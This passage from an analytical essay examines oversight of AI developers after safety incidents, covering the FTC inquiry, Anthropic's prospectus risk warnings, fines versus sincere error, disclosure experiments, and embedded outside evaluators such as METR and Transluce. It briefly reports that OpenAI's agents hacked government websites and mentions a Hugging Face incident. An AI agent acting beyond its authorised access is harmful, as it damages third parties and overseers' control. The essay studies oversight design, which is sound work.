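On 26 October, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the FTC then demanded testimony from the company's executives. By early November it had not named the executives, set a date for the testimony or taken formal action against either company, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has said that logs of the incidents showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, the companies will find it harder to present the incidents as uncontrollable.

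Anthropic's share offering brought its prospectus under the *Omnicare* rule. The filing spends 93 of its 335 pages on risks. One risk, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, is that models could develop faster than Anthropic can put adequate safety measures in place. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reported that Anthropic also promises to keep testing models before release but doesn't guarantee that its safeguards will work. These warnings give Anthropic some legal protection, because investors who read them can't easily say they expected certainty. But a warning that something "could" happen may mislead investors if the company knows it already has happened.

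Anthropic's investors can't do much about safety by voting. The seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). This could help the founders resist shareholders who want faster releases, but it also prevents shareholders from replacing founders whose judgement has become biased.

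OpenAI has moved its own offering to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The *Omnicare* rule won't apply to OpenAI's safety claims until the company sells shares through a registration statement. Until then, people who invest privately in OpenAI would generally have to prove a guilty state of mind to win a federal securities fraud case.

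### Why a fine may miss the sincere

Penalties work best on people who recognize the risk they are taking. Suppose that delaying a release would cost a company $400 million, and that it would have to pay a $5 billion fine if the model caused a disaster. An amoral executive who privately puts the chance of disaster at 10% expects to lose $500 million in fines, so he delays. An executive who has persuaded herself that the chance is 0.1% expects to lose only $5 million, so she releases the model. The fine would have to exceed $400 billion to change her decision.

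A large fine might still make her more careful, because she would have more to lose by being wrong, but the experiments give little reason to rely on this. When researchers paid debaters ten times more for accuracy, the debaters were still biased towards their own side. Philip Tetlock and Jennifer Lerner found in a 1999 review that accountability encourages open-minded thinking only under certain conditions, chiefly when people know beforehand that they will have to explain their reasoning to someone whose views they don't know. A fine imposed after a disaster meets few of those conditions.

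Regulators can avoid some of the problem of sincere error by penalizing a company for skipping a required test. An executive may be wrong about the risk, but she knows whether her staff ran the test.

Some safeguards can restrain both the liar and the sincere believer. If the company sets a limit before testing, a liar who ignores it leaves evidence, and a biased reviewer can't change it without noticing. The company must also decide in advance how many trials count, because a reviewer might sincerely think of each repeat as good science even though repeats make a wrong pass more likely. Suppose a model that should fail has a 20% chance of passing any one trial. If reviewers may repeat the trial up to five times and accept the first pass, its chance of passing rises to 67% (1 − 0.8⁵).

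Somebody who doesn't depend on the launch should also have the authority to stop it. They can overrule an executive without proving that the executive is dishonest, which makes the disagreement easier to raise. But they may be just as mistaken as the executive, and in a small industry they may hope to work for the company one day.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure is an easier remedy for a conflict of interest. A company can announce that it profits from releases and let readers discount what it says. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this idea in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005).

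Participants guessed the value of coins in a jar and earned more for accurate guesses. They saw the jar only briefly and from a distance, but received advice from people who had examined it closely. Advisers paid for the accuracy of the guess suggested about $16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if the guesser didn't know about their incentive, and about $24 if the guesser did. Guessers who knew about the incentive discounted the advice, but not by enough, so disclosure left them worse off.

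The advisers may have felt free to exaggerate after giving a warning, or they may have exaggerated because they expected people to discount their advice. A company that has admitted its interest could exaggerate for either reason, and its readers might also trust it more for being frank.

Later experiments were more encouraging about disclosure. Sunita Sah and Loewenstein reported in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could refuse a conflict of interest, having to disclose it led many of them to refuse it, and their advice improved. Sah reported in 2019 that disclosure could also reduce bias among advisers whose profession expects them to put clients first. Disclosure seems to help when people can avoid the conflict or have a strong norm to live up to.

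An AI company can't give up its interest in revenue, but it can stop tying safety reviewers' pay to on-time launches. It might do so sooner if it had to publish how it pays them.

### What Barkett and colleagues recommend

Barkett and colleagues want a separate authority to be able to halt releases. They also want companies to answer safety objections in writing and pass the objections to someone outside the chain of command that is under pressure to launch. Although these steps wouldn't make anyone agree with an objector, they would have helped on the night before the Challenger launch, when people at two of the three sites didn't know that Thiokol's engineers still objected.

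They also recommend a "pre-mortem", in which staff imagine before a release that it has failed and identify decisions that could have caused the failure. The lawsuit experiments support this, since negotiators reached agreement far more often after listing weaknesses in their own case. A company could adopt pre-mortems immediately at almost no cost, though its staff might soon treat them as a formality.

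Their more ambitious proposals call for outside evaluators who get access without needing the developer's cooperation, are funded by other sources and publish their own findings. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of the airlines and their regulator. Such a body would address both bias and lying, but only legislation could give it the power to enter a company that refuses access.

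Barkett and colleagues would add an anonymous, no-fault system for reporting incidents, modelled on one that American pilots use. It suits sincere error well because people who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet. But it conflicts with the FTC's approach, because a company whose incident reports may be used in a lawsuit has a reason to write fewer.

Aviation regulators deal with this conflict by considering state of mind. They generally don't penalize a pilot who promptly reports a violation, as long as it was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident. An AI regulator could make the same distinction, but it would have to judge whether a company's failure was inadvertent, which is harder for a decision that a hundred people discussed for a month than for a missed radio call.

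In October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which Ferguson co-chairs, officially required all AI companies to notify it immediately of safety incidents and to fix their causes, as Curi reported. This should weaken structural secrecy between the companies and the government, but it doesn't create the anonymous channel that a frightened junior employee might need.

### Evaluators inside the building

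The main remedy the companies themselves propose is to let outside evaluators work inside them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this on 12 September, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Six technology companies made a similar promise about external auditors in the White House accord they signed on 29 September, but the accord is voluntary.

There are good reasons to give evaluators access before a model is finished. Apollo Research, an evaluation organization, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to bad behaviour, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest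 in this conclusion, but OpenAI's own timeline of the incident supports it.

Anthropic announced its first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, but METR may publicly disagree with them. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what evaluators could publish, so Anthropic's final terms were better than its critics had reason to expect.

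Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs the company's approval to publish. If Anthropic withheld approval, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was protecting dangerous information or its reputation.

Four outside organizations signed agreements with OpenAI in November: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of partners and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to act. But he argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz hoped this first phase would lead to the fuller access.

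Conrad Stosz, who had objected to companies choosing their own auditors and terms, also told the Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times report, that it was unclear what "embedded evaluators" meant. He asked whether they could investigate thoroughly without losing their independence. Stosz is head of governance at Transluce, which had just revealed that OpenAI's agents had hacked government websites. OpenAI admitted Transluce anyway, which is a point in OpenAI's favour, but Transluce now works under terms it had to negotiate with the company it examines.

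The best evidence for his concern comes from factories in Gujarat, India. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution auditors whom the factories normally chose and paid. These auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for one pollutant, but independent checks found that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants cut their pollution.

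The reforms improved the audits without anyone having to prove that a particular auditor was dishonest. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let somebody else assign the evaluators. However, the experiment changed several conditions at once, so it doesn't establish which mattered most. Evaluators of AI also have to make harder judgements than whether a reading is above a limit, and nobody has shown that METR or Apollo falsifies anything.

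Financial independence may still not be enough. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that critics point to many personal and financial ties between METR and Anthropic, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) notes that evaluators and companies draw on some of the same funders. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to be independent and says they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. The rule on shares removes one source of bias, but it doesn't affect friendships, former jobs or shared beliefs about how AI should develop. Most people who know enough to evaluate these models have worked with someone who builds them.

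None of the announced agreements lets evaluators stop a release. Evaluators can make a company explain itself, which may be enough to restrain an executive who fears exposure. But an executive who sincerely thinks the evaluators are wrong can publish her disagreement and launch the model.

### What motive still predicts

Critics and regulators who design their remedies for both liars and sincere believers still have reasons to care which they face, partly because it helps predict how a company will respond to evidence. A motivated believer has to justify her belief to herself, so a sufficiently clear result can change her mind. A liar already knows about the danger and will change course only if staying silent becomes worse for him. It therefore makes sense to give believers better tests and to give a liar's employees a safe way to report him.

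Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has seen signs that at least some people at the companies can still be persuaded. He told Mills that current employees invite him to speak about AI safety, and that people there keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" The people who invite a critic are probably the least settled in their views, so this is weak evidence that the people who decide on releases can be persuaded.

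Motive also helps predict whether a company will keep its promises. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He also said Anthropic would not give in to business or political pressure.

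In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz had read the company's prospectus as a weaker commitment, under which Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would slow frontier AI development only if the rest of the industry did too. That reading can be reconciled with the listing-day promise, because a company could delay its own unsafe model while refusing to slow down alone when it thinks its models are safe. But the promise sounds stronger, and someone deciding how far to rely on it would want to know whether Amodei meant it.

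He has worried about AI for a long time, which is some reason to think he did. Olson reported that even the investor Gavin Baker, who opposes putting a few people in control of AI, called him surely sincere about his September proposals, while noting that they would be good for his business. Sincere people are more likely than cynics to keep a promise that no longer serves their interests.

However, Amodei promised to wait until Anthropic has "confidence", which motivated reasoning can produce too early. An executive who deceived himself about a model's safety could release it and believe he had kept the promise, whereas a cynic would know he was breaking it. If Anthropic promised instead not to release a major model until METR had published its assessment, outsiders could check whether it had kept its word, and its executives would have to wait however confident they felt.
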